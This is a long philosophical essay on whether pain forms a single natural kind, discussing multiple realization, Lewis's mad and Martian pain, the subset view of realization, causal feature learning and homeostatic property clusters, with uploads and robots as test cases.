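Pereboom and Kornblith also object to reducing pain to a disjunction of physical states. They argue that statements about open-ended disjunctions cannot be laws, because laws explain and these statements do not. Suppose Mary walks down the street because she wants an ice cream and believes that she can buy one there. Saying instead that she is in physical state P1 or P2 or P3 and so on, and that anything in one of those states will move along a certain path, does not tell us why she is walking there.

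Jaworski (2002), in *Multiple-Realizability, Explanation and the Disjunctive Move*, doubts that disjunction is what makes disjunctive physical explanations unsatisfying. A list of exactly which of Mary's neurons are active and which of her muscles are contracting is no more satisfying, and it contains no "or". An explanation that she wants an ice cream, or wants the people spying on her to think she enjoys ice cream, or wants to see Pedro, who sells it, is disjunctive and open-ended, but it isn't obviously useless. Jaworski suggests that the physical vocabulary puts us off, but if that were enough to spoil an explanation, physics would explain nothing.

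Pereboom and Kornblith could retreat to the claim that the disjunctions don't explain particular psychological facts. Then the disjunctions might still figure in laws of some other sort, which is all a reductionist needs. Jaworski adds that what people want from an explanation depends on the occasion. Nobody doubts that chemistry reduces to physics, even though a derivation from quantum mechanics may give no intuitive grasp of a chemical reaction. For a reduction as complex as that of psychology, a working derivation may be enough.

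Jaworski has removed one objection to disjunctive laws but hasn't shown that any such laws exist. His point about occasions still bears on valued categories. The woman with the particle description wants to find the pains, not to understand why Mary went out. An ugly disjunction would let her do that as well as an elegant law would, provided she had some way of knowing it was complete.

### Mad pain and Martian pain

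David Lewis held a view close to Kim's. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* he defines a mental state as whatever state fills a certain functional role, so pain in humans is the neural state that fills the pain role. The word "pain" works rather like "the winning number", which refers to 7 after one draw and to 12 after another. Lewis therefore need not claim that filling the role is the same property as being one of the states that fill it.

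Lewis's 1980 essay *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* tests the view on two characters (described briefly in Alward 2004, *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain*). The madman has human pain, but without its usual causes and effects. The Martian's pain has the usual causes and effects, but the state that plays this role in him is the inflation of cavities in his feet. A functionalist has to deny that the madman is in pain, and someone who identifies pain with C-fibre firing has to deny that the Martian is. Lewis thought both were in pain.

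Lewis's solution is that a creature is in pain when it is in the state that fills the pain role for the appropriate population. The madman's population is human beings, and the Martian's is Martians. C-fibre firing fills the role in most humans, so the madman is in pain when his C-fibres fire, whatever that makes him do. Lewis gave four considerations for choosing a population. Perhaps it should be us, since "pain" is our word. It should preferably be one that the creature belongs to, and one in which the creature is not exceptional. And it should be a natural kind, such as a species.

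These considerations can conflict. Two of them favour judging an upload by the human standard, since human beings are "us" and a natural kind. By that standard the upload feels no pain, because it lacks C-fibres. But it is an ordinary member of the population of uploads, and by their standard it can be in pain. It is hard to decide which population is right without already having a view on whether uploads suffer.

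A worse problem gave *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide* (2011) its title. If a madman is in pain because of what his state does in other people, he would stop being in pain if enough of those people died or changed, because his state would no longer fill the role of pain in his population. This would happen although nothing in him had changed. Counting the dead as members of the population would avoid this result when people die, but his pain would still depend on other people, and someone who wants to relieve it would reasonably expect to have to do something to him.

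Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, maintains that having pain and feeling pain are the same thing, so a theory of which states are pain is already a theory of which states feel painful. To the objection that no amount of science tells you what Vegemite tastes like, he answers that knowing what a taste is like is a set of abilities, such as recognizing it, imagining it, and predicting whether you would want a second helping. He compares a machine that stores a full description of a pattern but has no template for spotting it, and so lacks an ability but no information. If he is right, the woman with the particle description may be in much the same position, with everything about pain in her description but in a form she couldn't use.

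### Several sets and one concept

Kim's view is less damaging than it first appears for someone who values pain relief. Within each structure type, provided the type isn't too narrow, a rule picks out a set of micro-configurations. In humans, these are the ones that include Nh, and a drug company could use that rule. The functionalist rule still covers pain across all structure types, even if no property corresponds to "pain", because people can apply a concept by its criteria whether or not it matches a scientific kind. For example, a school can count its tables although tables aren't a scientific kind.

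On Kim's view, the concept is the only reason to treat the sets as belonging together. If somebody proposed to relieve human pain and ignore Martian pain, a believer in one kind could reply that they are the same thing, while Kim could reply only that both fall under the same concept. That reply has some force, since the woman started with the concept. But Kim says that the concept is only as clear as its criteria are explicit, coherent and complete, and the woman can't use physics to correct her mistakes if she spells out H badly.

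She would also have trouble adding up pain across species. Suppose that a new fishing method spares a thousand fishermen some pain in their hands but injures a thousand octopuses. To know whether there is now less pain overall, she has to compare the fishermen's pain with the octopuses'. Local reduction might give her a physical measure for each species, such as how strongly Nh is active in a human, but no way to convert one measure into the other. Any conversion would have to come from pain's functional role, perhaps from how much a creature will give up to make the state stop.

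## Kinds defined by shared causal powers

Kim's argument rests on the principle that each instance of pain has exactly the causal powers of its realizer, but his reason for it only rules out pains with powers their realizers lack. If a pain had only some of its realizer's powers, physics could still account for all of them. *The Subset View of Realization* quotes another statement of the principle in which Kim allows for this possibility, saying that the powers of the mental instance are identical with "(perhaps, a subset of)" the powers of the physical one.

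On the subset account, a physical property P realizes a higher-level property M when P has every causal power M has and at least one more. Jessica Wilson published a version of the account in 1999 and Sydney Shoemaker in 2001. On this view, C-fibre firing shares with pain the power to make someone pull a hand back, but it also has the power to make a nerve cell take up a biological tracer, which pain lacks.

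We often divide up powers in this way between features that occur together, as the pain and the firing do. Wilson (2024), in *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence*, illustrates this with a magnet. It attracts pins because it is magnetic, not because it has mass, and it falls when dropped because it has mass, not because it is magnetic. For Wilson, talking about a feature's powers just means talking about what the feature contributes to effects in given circumstances.

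Kim's argument then does not reach its last steps, because the human and octopus states share the powers that belong to pain, even though their total powers differ. Kim's own principle that states belong to the same kind if they have similar causal powers therefore favours a single kind. To show that pain is also a single property, Shoemaker needs the further claim that, within any one world, properties with the same causal profile are identical. In *Realization, Powers, and Property Identity* (2011), he says that this claim was a commitment of his earlier work, parts of which he was by then correcting.

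Lenny Clapp applied the idea to lists of realizers in a 2001 paper on disjunctive properties. Clapp counts a disjunctive property as genuine, rather than an arbitrary list, if all the items on the list share some causal powers. The property then has just those powers. Shoemaker's 2007 book, *Physical Realization*, also counts some disjunctions as properties but not others, as Brian McLaughlin explains in his review for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. So a reductionist who accepts the right sort of disjunction and a defender of pain as one kind may be describing the same property.

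### Three creatures and a lawnmower

Suppose that each of three creatures has just been injured, and that the state it is in has these powers (all invented):

- Human: {a, b, c, d}
- Octopus: {a, b, c, e}
- Alien: {a, b, f}

Here a is the power to make the creature recoil from what injured it, b the power to make it tend the wound, and c the power to make it avoid the same thing in future. Each of the others belongs to only one creature. For example, d might be the power to make it cry out, e the power to turn its skin pale, and f the power to heat its feet.

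If pain's powers are {a, b}, all three creatures are in pain. If they are {a, b, c}, only the human and the octopus are. Either list settles new cases, since one only has to check whether a new creature's state has the listed powers. Each list therefore picks out a principled set of states, and the subset account does not determine which set is pain.

Defining kinds by shared causal powers does rule out some groupings. No set of powers includes the human and the alien but excludes the octopus, because the octopus's state has every power that the other two share. For the same reason, no set includes the octopus and the alien but excludes the human. This rules out the silliest classification that the woman with the particle description had to consider, without relying on a judgment that it is silly.

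The number of candidate sets also depends on which creatures are under comparison. The robot lawnmower that reverses when it hits a stone arguably has a, along with some power g of its own. Once it joins the list, {a} alone becomes a third candidate:

| Powers required | Human | Octopus | Alien | Lawnmower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| {a, b} | yes | yes | yes | no |
| {a, b, c} | yes | yes | no | no |

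For the woman who wants less pain, the choice between the last two rows decides whether she should do anything for the alien.

### Do subsets come too cheaply?

*The Subset View of Realization* raises a general worry about defining properties by sets of causal powers. If {A, B, C} defines a property, it is unclear why {A, B} or {C} doesn't. And if any set will do, one could declare that a single property gives a coffee cup both its power to leave a round mark in clay and its power to look ivory.

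Part of the surplus is harmless, because different sets of powers often pick out the same things. Among the human, octopus and alien, {a}, {b} and {a, b} each pick out all three creatures, while {c}, {a, c}, {b, c} and {a, b, c} each pick out the same two. The seven sets of powers therefore produce only two groupings.

A second example in the same manuscript is harder to deal with. Salt and sugar share the power to dissolve in water, but no science has a kind "salt-sugar". Water splits salt into sodium and chloride ions, while sugar molecules stay whole and separate from one another. The shared power is real, but it comes about in different ways, and a chemist can infer almost nothing else about either substance from it. The alien's recoil might be like this, since its wiring is different throughout.

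The manuscript's suggested remedy is to count only powers that tend to occur together, so that finding one is good evidence of the others. An object that looks spherical, for example, will probably also roll down a slope and leave a round dent in clay. There should also be some reason why the powers go together, though it need not be a shared internal property. Natural selection and aerodynamics give the wings of different birds similar powers, and neural networks trained for the same task, with the same inputs and outputs, should behave alike even if their connections differ. By this test, {a, b} has a good claim to be a kind if creatures that recoil from injury usually tend their wounds too. The test may favour {a, b, c} equally, which would leave the choice between the two sets open.

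Wilson (2024), in *Author Meets Critics Session on Metaphysical Emergence*, largely leaves it to scientists to discover which subsets of powers belong to genuine features. She welcomes Francesca Bellazzi's proposal about vitamin B12, which has four chemical forms that serve the same biochemical function. Bellazzi proposes that the powers that make up this function are the ones evolution has indirectly selected. But the vitamin has more than one role in the body, including in making DNA and blood cells. One structure can therefore supply several subsets of powers, each a candidate for a genuine feature. Wilson doubts that there will be a single explanation of why some higher-level features exist and others don't.

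Even if scientists accepted both {a, b} and {a, b, c} as real features, no one could infer from that which of the two to care about.

### When do two creatures share a power?

Telling when two powers are the same is harder than the letters suggest because, as with functional roles, finer descriptions leave less for different creatures to share. A human recoils by contracting muscles that pull on bones, and an octopus has no bones. If we describe recoil muscle by muscle, the two have no power in common, and a has to be split into a₁ and a₂. They do share a power if we describe it as moving the injured part away from whatever injured it.

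McLaughlin found a sharper form of this problem in an example of Shoemaker's. The belief that it is raining, together with a desire to stay dry and a belief that umbrellas keep off rain, makes a person take an umbrella. Suppose that the physical state P1 realizes the rain belief in humans and produces this effect by combining with P2, P3 and P4, the realizers of the other states involved. In some other creature, Pw realizes the belief and combines with Px, Py and Pz, and neither creature can be in the other's states. If combining with P2, P3 and P4 is one of the rain belief's powers, Pw lacks it and so does not realize the belief. By the same reasoning, P1 does not realize the belief if its powers include combining with Px, Py and Pz. The account would then exclude standard cases of the multiple realization it is meant to explain.

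One repair is to describe the power in terms of other mental states, as the power to combine with a desire to stay dry, which both P1 and Pw have. But the woman with the particle description would then have to know which physical states are desires to stay dry before she could tell which are beliefs that it is raining. Functionalists avoid this circularity by specifying all the states together, as in a machine table. The subset account can use the same method, but it then faces the functionalist's problem of how much detail to put in the table.

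Shoemaker's powers are also conditional. Being knife-shaped gives a thing the power to cut wood if it is also made of steel, and a knife-shaped piece of butter has that conditional power too. Conditional powers help explain how Putnam's animal, whose motor nerves have all been cut, can still be in pain. Its state can't make it recoil, but the state still has the power to do so if the nerves are intact. An upload without a body might be in pain for the same reason, since its state would make a body recoil if it had one.

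The conditions need some limit, though. If an engineer connected a doorbell to a robot arm in the right way, pressing the bell would make the arm recoil from a flame, but nobody thinks that a doorbell on a front door already has any part of pain. A natural limit is that the conditions may supply the limbs but not the organization that controls them. This rules out the doorbell but not the upload, though the limit comes from a view about what matters to pain, not from the idea of a power.

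Kenneth Aizawa and Carl Gillett raise a different objection to the account in *Multiple Realization and Methodology in the Neurological and Psychological Sciences*. They describe the channels that let potassium ions pass quickly into or out of a nerve cell while blocking other ions. Each channel consists of several protein sub-units. When the electric charge nearby changes, the sub-units shift position and together form a gate. No sub-unit has the power to let potassium through quickly, so the channel's powers can't be a subset of any sub-unit's powers. Aizawa and Gillett conclude that the parts' powers together result in the power of the whole.

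That is a good objection to the view that the realizers are properties of the parts. It matters less if the realizer is the arrangement of the whole channel, because that arrangement does let potassium through. The woman's case is the second kind, since each of her micro-configurations is a complete arrangement of a system. But she would still have to work out from the parts what an arrangement can do, which is the relation that Aizawa and Gillett describe.

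A last gap concerns causes. Shoemaker's full definition covers what can bring a state about as well as what it can bring about. A realizer has all of pain's possible effects but only some of its possible causes, because anything that fires either Alexander's C-fibres or Madeleine's Q-fibres can cause pain. McLaughlin points out that a realizer therefore need not have pain's whole causal profile, so the definition alone does not guarantee that someone whose C-fibres are firing is in pain. That guarantee requires a further assumption about pain, that whatever has all of its effects is a case of it. The assumption seems natural, but people who think that a perfect functional copy of a person might feel nothing would reject it.

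### Does the realizer still do all the causing?

When someone burns a hand and pulls it back, the neural state is enough to cause the movement. If the pain causes it too, the movement seems to have two sufficient causes, like a window hit by two rocks at once, each enough to break it. Kim used this "exclusion problem" against the view that mental properties are real but not identical to physical ones.

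In *Non-Reductive Realization and the Powers-Based Subset Strategy*, Wilson avoids causal overdetermination by requiring the particular powers of the realized state on a given occasion to be a proper subset of the powers its realizer has on that occasion. The pain's power to move the hand is then the same power as the neural state's, so the two states do not each cause the movement separately.

Bennett (2024), in *Emergence, Exclusion, and the Proper Subset of Powers Strategy*, thinks this solution requires more than it appears to. The pain's power must be numerically the same as the neural state's, not just exactly similar. Two children who throw identical rocks in identical ways have exactly similar powers, and the window's breaking still has two sufficient causes. There must therefore be facts about how many powers a state has and which is which. Yet Wilson says that her talk of powers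 is only shorthand and commits her to no particular theory of them. Bennett asks Wilson to show how these positions are compatible, without claiming that they aren't.

Bennett's own solution does not rely on powers being countable. It holds that two causes overdetermine an effect only if each would still have produced it without the other. If the neural state cannot occur without the pain, there is no case in which it produces the effect alone, so the two do not overdetermine it. Wilson replies that this test fails for some ordinary cases. Two children might agree that each will throw at a window only if the other does. Neither would then have thrown alone, but their throws still overdetermine the window's breaking.

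A related complaint is that the realizer already accounts for everything the pain does, so the pain is superfluous. *The Subset View of Realization* answers that the two explain different things. C-fibre firing explains why Alexander pulled his hand back, and Q-fibre firing explains why Madeleine did, but neither explains why both of them did the same thing. That explanation has to mention what their states have in common. The paper also argues that the complaint's reasoning would wrongly rule out properties such as mass. If a property U included every power a given object has, U would already account for everything the object's mass does, but nobody would conclude that mass isn't a real property.

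Someone sorting micro-configurations doesn't need to settle most of this dispute, because the configurations whose powers include a and b are the same whether pain or its realizer moves the hand. But another of Bennett's points does matter for the sorting. Wilson stipulates in her definition that a realized feature has at least one power, which doesn't show that pain has any. Someone who thinks the feeling of pain causes nothing would say that {a, b} belongs only to the neural state. The rule would then pick out states that usually accompany pain, which is useful to know but isn't what the person sorting was looking for.

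### Grouping configurations by their effects

Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt developed a related but more exact idea, causal feature learning, in *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2014). They started from the pixels of an image and looked for the larger feature that causes a response to the image. They grouped two pixel configurations together when intervening to produce one gives each value of a chosen outcome the same probability as intervening to produce the other.

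"Intervening" means bringing the configuration about from outside, instead of waiting for it to occur. A burn both reddens the skin and makes people pull their hands back, so red skin and withdrawal are correlated. But painting someone's hand red doesn't make them pull it back. Grouping configurations by observation alone would therefore put those with red hands in a class of their own, while grouping them by the effects of intervention would not.

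Here are five micro-configurations, with invented chances of two outcomes:

| Configuration | Chance of withdrawal | Chance of learned avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

If the outcome is withdrawal, the classes are {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}. The rule allows only one of the 52 ways to sort five configurations into groups. Every configuration has the same chances as itself, and any two that match a third match each other, so "has the same chances as" is an equivalence relation and puts each configuration in exactly one class. A sixth configuration would belong to the first class if its chance of withdrawal were 0.9, with no further decision needed.

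If the outcome is learned avoidance, the classes are {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5}. This grouping is also unique, but configuration 3 is now with 4 and 5 instead of 1 and 2. Requiring configurations to match on both outcomes gives {1, 2}, {3} and {4, 5}. Adding outcomes can split these classes but never merge them. With enough outcomes, including what an electrode would record, every configuration would probably end up in its own class.

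This rule also leaves a choice, but the choice is easier to see. Someone has to name the outcome, and the physical facts then determine which states belong together. The method has had some success with real data. Kinney and Watson report in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* (2020) that Chalupka and colleagues applied it to wind speeds and sea surface temperatures in part of the western Pacific, and the resulting clusters revealed large-scale weather patterns that include El Niño and La Niña. *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* (2024) starts from a different question, how far one can compress a variable while keeping control of its effect. It arrives at the same classes when the method has to keep full control and may use exactly as many categories as there are classes.

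Nobody could produce every possible brain state to see its effects, but Chalupka and colleagues proved a theorem that reduces the number an experimenter needs to produce. The experimenter first groups brain states by how likely each effect is when those states occur naturally. For almost all probability distributions, each true causal class is one of these groups or several of them merged. If a million states fall into six groups, the experimenter needs to produce only one state from each. A distribution chosen at random would almost never be an exception, but Kinney and Watson point out that this matters only to someone who accepts that way of measuring how common exceptions are.

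### Almost the same effects

Because the rule requires exact equality, configuration 2 would no longer belong with configuration 1 if it had a 0.89 chance of causing withdrawal. *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (2025) assumes finitely many classes. But if the chance of withdrawal rises smoothly from 0.1 to 0.9 as an injury gets worse, the rule gives infinitely many classes, and someone has to decide where to draw the lines.

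When members of a class have unequal effects, putting something into the class may have no definite effect. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) describes two variables, X1 and X2, of which only X1 affects something downstream. Adding two to either variable raises their average by one, but only adding it to X1 changes what is downstream, so "raising the average" has no definite effect. Likewise, in the example above, "putting an animal into the withdrawal class" has no definite effect on learned avoidance, because the chance of avoidance is 0.8 in configurations 1 and 2 but 0.2 in configuration 3. *Phenomenological Causality* suggests that much everyday causal talk concerns variables like this. If so, a rule requiring exact equality may not fit the categories that people actually use, including pain.

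Kinney and Watson think the goals of whoever uses the classes should decide which differences count. In their invented example, a person can smoke Marlboros, smoke another brand or not smoke, and the choice affects how likely they are to die in each of four age ranges. The chance of dying before 50 is 0.026 with Marlboros, 0.024 with another brand and 0.001 without smoking. Because 0.026 and 0.024 differ, causal feature learning treats the two kinds of smoker as separate classes. It also groups the effects, and it puts death before 50 together with death after 90 because the two happen to be as likely as each other for each of the three choices.

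Their alternative uses a table of how much the person values each combination of habit and age at death. The expected values are about 1,772 for smoking Marlboros, 1,729 for smoking another brand and 1,947 for not smoking. Two options belong to the same class if both have the highest expected value or if neither does. Neither way of smoking has the highest expected value, so they form one class, "smoking". The two ages at death form separate classes because the person values them differently.

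This gives the grouping most people would expect, but it changes with the person's tastes. If someone enjoys Marlboros enough to add 300 to every value in that row, the expected value rises to 2,072 and becomes the best. The other brand and not smoking then form a single class, "not Marlboros". That class is sensible for deciding what to buy, but it reflects the person's tastes and is not a discovery about tobacco.

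The same thing happens with the five configurations. If the woman must bring one of them about and cares only about preventing learned avoidance, then 3, 4 and 5 are tied for best. If she also minds withdrawal, however slightly, only 4 and 5 are best. So whether configuration 3 counts among the best depends on her values. But she minds people hurting, not hands moving away from hot stoves, and to value the configurations on that basis she would already have to know which of them hurt.

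## Kinds as clusters of properties held together by mechanisms

Salt and sugar share a power, but almost nothing else follows from it. Boyd's *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds* (1991) starts from the opposite case, in which many properties occur together because something makes them do so.

He was responding to the philosopher Ian Hacking. As Boyd read him, Hacking held that if the members of a group only resemble one another, the way relatives do, then people have made the group and nature hasn't. Boyd answers that such resemblances often have a cause. He calls these groups homeostatic property cluster kinds, and his account of them goes roughly like this:

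1. Certain properties often occur together.
2. One or more mechanisms bring this about. They are "homeostatic" because they work a little like the processes that keep body temperature steady.
3. The properties and the mechanisms together define the kind. Researchers have to find out which of them count, and how much.
4. A member can lack some of the properties, and there need not be any property that every member has.
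5. When some of the properties are missing or a mechanism has failed, it can happen that nothing settles whether the thing belongs.

### Species as the model

Boyd models kinds on biological species. Members of *Canis lupus*, a species that on some classifications includes dogs, tend to have long snouts, strong canine teeth and tails, because they have similar ancestors and grow up in similar conditions. But a bulldog has a short snout and a Pembroke corgi has no tail, as *What's my age again?* mentions. Of the mechanisms that keep members of a species similar, Boyd emphasizes interbreeding, which moves genes between populations.

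Species also show why Boyd expects borderline cases. New species form through populations that are partway between the old species and the new one. A sharp line through those populations would hide the variation that evolution depends on, so he thinks a more precise definition would be worse.

He doesn't think every category works like this. The definition of "gene" should owe little to convention, while the definition of "fish fork" should be largely arbitrary. Being legally married in New York State is a mixture, since it depends both on consent, which is psychologically real, and on who counts as properly ordained clergy. Money and person may well be mixtures too. The woman with the particle description needs the definition of pain to owe little to convention, like that of "gene".

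### How a cluster differs from a list

A cluster can look like a long disjunction. Suppose a kind has five typical properties and a thing belongs if it has at least three of them (Boyd sets no such number). There are 10 ways to have exactly three of the five, 5 ways to have exactly four and 1 way to have all five, so the rule is equivalent to a disjunction of 16 combinations.

Kim's list consisted of realizers, Nh or Nr or Nm, and gave no reason to expect any particular fourth entry. The 16 combinations, by contrast, belong together because the same mechanism tends to produce all five properties and sometimes fails to produce one or two.

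To illustrate how this helps with a new case, suppose that the mechanism works in half the animals of a region. Each of the five properties has a 0.9 chance of being present if the mechanism works and a 0.1 chance if it doesn't, independently of the others in either case. Before anyone looks at an animal, the chance that it has any given property is 0.5. Suppose someone then finds that it has three of the properties. The chance of those three is 0.9³ = 0.729 if the mechanism works and 0.1³ = 0.001 if it doesn't, so the odds are 729 to 1 that it works in this animal, and the chance of a fourth property is about 0.90.

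If no mechanism linked the properties and each had an independent 0.5 chance of being present, finding three would leave the chance of a fourth at 0.5. The woman was in a similar position when she had only a list of past verdicts.

### Whose mechanism?

If a mechanism defines a kind, we need a way to tell when two things have the same mechanism. On Boyd's account, it seems we should split schizophrenia into two disorders if it turns out to have two quite different mechanisms, and merge major and minor depression if they turn out to share one. Craver argues in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* that such decisions always depend partly on convention.

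Onishi and Serpico (2021), in *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms*, divide the challenge into three problems:

- **Boundaries.** Someone has to decide which factors are parts of the mechanism. The memory of a bad injection can make the next one hurt more, but is memory part of the mechanism of pain, or just one of the conditions in which it operates?
- **Detail.** Two patients may have the same mechanism in outline but not molecule by molecule.
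- **Branching causes.** People catch HIV in several ways that lead to the same disease process, whereas syphilis can produce different clusters of symptoms in different circumstances. Someone who wants to prevent HIV infection has reason to group cases by route, and someone who wants to treat it has reason to group them by process.

Muhammad Ali Khalidi tried to avoid defining kinds by strict mechanisms, treating them instead as points in a causal network from which many effects flow. Gold's atomic number is part of such a point because many of gold's other properties depend on it. Onishi and Serpico reply that this leaves the same choices open. Gold has some of its properties only at certain temperatures, so one can either treat temperature as a background condition or include it in the point and count gold at different temperatures as different kinds.

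Like Todorović and Bregant's point about arbitrary categories, this is less damaging than it might seem. Onishi and Serpico acknowledge that Boyd accepted some dependence on interests. Once a doctor has decided to treat HIV rather than prevent it, the facts determine which patients belong together. But the woman's purpose is to reduce pain, and she can't draw the mechanism's boundary to suit that purpose without already knowing what pain is.

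### Clusters without a mechanism

Slater (2014), in *Natural Kindness*, would drop the requirement that a mechanism hold the cluster together. A thermostat is a clear example of a homeostatic mechanism, but it keeps a guest room at a steady temperature only while it stays switched on. Slater imagines building a robot to switch it back on whenever it fails, but then something must keep the robot working too. So having a mechanism does not guarantee a stable cluster.

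Slater argues that a cluster of properties can be stable without a mechanism. Two species of fruit fly, *Drosophila persimilis* and *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, are so alike that biologists at first thought them physically identical. They don't interbreed, so gene exchange can't be keeping them similar. Slater thinks they are alike mainly because nothing has disturbed what they inherited from a common ancestor. A defender of Boyd could say that inheritance is the mechanism (and some philosophers do define certain kinds by copying from a common source). Slater thinks this is ad hoc, because inheritance is also inexact enough to let species change. If it counts as a mechanism only when the resemblance lasts, it doesn't explain why the resemblance lasts.

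Slater requires only that the properties be "cliquish". If five friends usually go about together, someone who sees three of them at the mall can expect the other two to be nearby. Likewise, a cluster is stable if having some of its properties makes it probable that a thing has all of them. Each science can decide how high that probability must be.

Onishi and Serpico think this is too thin, because some scientific inferences depend on knowing the underlying process. Someone who knows that the friends arrive together because only one of them has a car can predict what will happen when the car breaks down, but someone who has only seen them together can't. The woman is asking about octopuses, uploads and aliens, where the usual conditions may well not hold.

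Species whose members vary widely raise a different objection. Peacocks grow long trains and peahens don't, and this difference is as stable as any resemblance between them, so an account of only what keeps members alike leaves out something important. Boyd's defenders can put conditional properties into the cluster, such as growing a long train if male. Pain might need the same treatment, since a hurt child cries and a hurt rabbit may keep still. But with enough conditions, almost any collection of creatures would fit a single cluster, so the conditions need support from a mechanism or from a pattern that also holds in cases nobody used to write them.

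### Do the parts of pain stay together?

Diseases look like good examples of Boyd's kinds. According to *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* (2026), a disease's symptoms, prognosis and response to treatment tend to occur together because of a mechanism, the disordered process in the body. Pain may be similar. When someone burns a hand, signals of tissue damage reach the brain, the experience is unpleasant, the person guards the hand and learns to be careful with the stove, and an analgesic helps.

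These parts don't always occur together. People with pain asymbolia, a rare condition that usually follows brain damage, report that a pinprick or a burn is painful but don't seem to mind it. They may not pull away, and some smile. On the standard interpretation, they feel pain without its motivational component. Duval and Klein (2025) prefer another interpretation, but they think two critics of the standard one, Griffith and Kind, have given weak reasons for rejecting it. They also argue that resolving the debate requires addressing how to classify asymbolia as a neurological condition.

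On Boyd's account, asymbolia could be a borderline case, like a population halfway between two species, and there may be no fact about whether it is pain. That is easier to accept about fruit flies than about pain. The woman wants less pain because it hurts people. If a pinprick really doesn't bother the asymbolic patient, she has little reason to relieve what he feels, whatever the right classification is, though she might still worry that he will injure himself. So unpleasantness matters to her much more than the other parts of the cluster, and she can't learn that from research into which properties tend to occur together.

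People with congenital insensitivity to pain are born unable to feel pain anywhere in the body, so the condition is not a borderline case of pain. As children they may bite their tongues or walk on broken bones, because injuries neither hurt nor make them protect the injured part. In one form of the condition, mutations disable a sodium channel in the nerve cells that detect damage. This is fairly good evidence for Boyd's picture, because a single fault removes the unpleasantness, the guarding and much of the learning together, as one would expect if a common mechanism normally produced them.

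Asymbolia suggests that later stages depend on further mechanisms, which can fail separately. Corns (2014), in *Unpleasantness, Motivational Oomph, and Painfulness*, argues that unpleasantness and motivational force can each occur without the other, and that even together they are not enough to make an experience painful. Nausea seems a good example of the last point, since it is unpleasant and motivates people to act but isn't pain.

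### Real, but not a scientific kind

Jennifer Corns argues against treating pain as a scientific kind. In *Why pain is not a natural kind*, Corns (2017) calls a kind natural to the extent that it is useful in scientific explanations and predictions. She argues that every pain results from many mechanisms at once, including those for memory, cognition and inflammation, and that these combine differently in each case. Aspirin often helps a headache because it acts on inflammation, but it does nothing when another mechanism matters more. Dividing pain into types such as headache doesn't help, because headaches differ among themselves too. She concludes that scientists will always do better by generalizing about the mechanisms than about pain.

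Corns (2023), in *Promiscuous Kinds and Individual Minds*, calls pain a promiscuous kind, one that is most useful in explanations and predictions outside science, but she does not deny that pains are real. If a stranger is writhing on the ground, bystanders can't observe her inflammatory mechanisms. The best first thought is that she is in pain, because it suggests what to ask and what help to look for. The everyday category is also useful in the clinic, where a doctor starts from the patient's report of pain and uses it to find a mechanism to treat.

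Matthew Fulkerson objects that differences between individual pains don't matter if the pains share enough to support generalizations, such as that music can relieve pain. Corns replies that music reduces unpleasant feeling in general, so the better generalization is about unpleasant feeling. Coninx, in *The notorious neurophilosophy of pain*, proposes treating pains as a family whose members resemble one another in overlapping ways, which would allow useful predictions without a common brain process. She hopes, for example, that patterns of brain activity will predict who develops chronic pain. Corns points out that the same patterns might predict chronic itch, as Coninx admits, and takes this as a reason to generalize about a wider class of bodily sensations.

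Corns would remove "pain" from a science whenever another category works better, and she thinks one always does. But a broader category is not always better. Grief is unpleasant but doesn't make people guard an ankle, so "unpleasant feeling" is a poor predictor of guarding. "Signals of tissue damage" is a better one, though the asymbolic patient may have the signals without the guarding. Pain seems to predict guarding better than either alone. Corns would presumably answer that some combination of mechanisms would predict it better still. That may be true, but nobody has yet shown it for every generalization about pain.

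Another reply is that one can't remove pain from science and keep it in everyday life. Colin Klein argues that if science and everyday talk are separate enterprises, it is unclear why everyday talk should be a reason to believe in pains. If science is only a more careful version of common sense, he argues, pain should survive in both or in neither. Gligorov (2025), in *Eliminativism Redux*, also challenges the separation. Corns accepts that science and everyday talk classify things separately, and says that everyday talk is justified by its usefulness, just as biology can keep referring to water whatever chemists do with the word.

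If Corns is right, the woman can still recognize pain in people she meets, but she can't expect science to give her one mechanism to look for in the particles. Hardcastle (2024) finds a similar suspicion behind several recent theories, that pain has no specific neural correlate. She also couldn't replace people's own reports with brain data. iCog's *The frustrating family of pain* explains that researchers learn what a pattern of brain activity does only by correlating it with something else, which for pain is usually the person's own description. Relying on brain data alone could also lead doctors to dismiss patients who say they hurt.

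### The same cluster from a different mechanism

Suppose engineers build a robot with damage sensors. When something injures its arm, it holds the arm still, gives up other goals to end the state it is in, and avoids the cause in future. A technician can stop all this with a command that works much like an analgesic. The robot has no nerve cells, and software controls all its behavior.

Whether the robot shares a mechanism with people depends on how the mechanism is described. They share one if it is any process that registers damage, gives it priority over other concerns and changes later behaviour, but not if it consists of sodium channels and nerve fibres. This is Craver's problem about detail again, and functionalists had the same trouble deciding how finely to describe a role.

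Research might narrow the choice. Engineers could cut the sensor signals and see whether the guarding and the learning stop together, as they largely do in congenital insensitivity to pain. They could also look for a fault that removes the urgency but leaves the signals intact, as in pain asymbolia. If the robot's properties separated in the same ways as the human ones, there would be a case for treating both clusters as one kind when predicting behaviour. Slater would require only that, among such robots, some of the properties reliably indicate the rest.

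It is much harder to see how to test for unpleasantness. *Methodological Encounters with the Phenomenal Kind* describes a parallel problem in the study of consciousness. Suppose that most people in a sample who report a conscious experience have both a local resonance within the cortex and a long-range synchrony that makes information available throughout the brain. Researchers then find someone with only the local resonance. The sample can't settle whether this person is conscious, because either process could have been responsible for the experiences reported. The robot poses the same difficulty, since in people the organization and the nerve cells have always occurred together. The human evidence fits equally well with the view that the organization makes a state unpleasant and the view that nerve cells are required.

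The earlier odds of 729 to 1 don't apply to the robot either, because they depended on the properties being rare in animals without the mechanism. Engineers can install guarding and avoidance in a machine whether or not anything in it is unpleasant. An actor's limp is poor evidence of a sore leg for the same reason. The robot's behaviour would be better evidence if nobody had designed or trained it to act hurt.

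## Kinds defined by causal history, and the Swampman case

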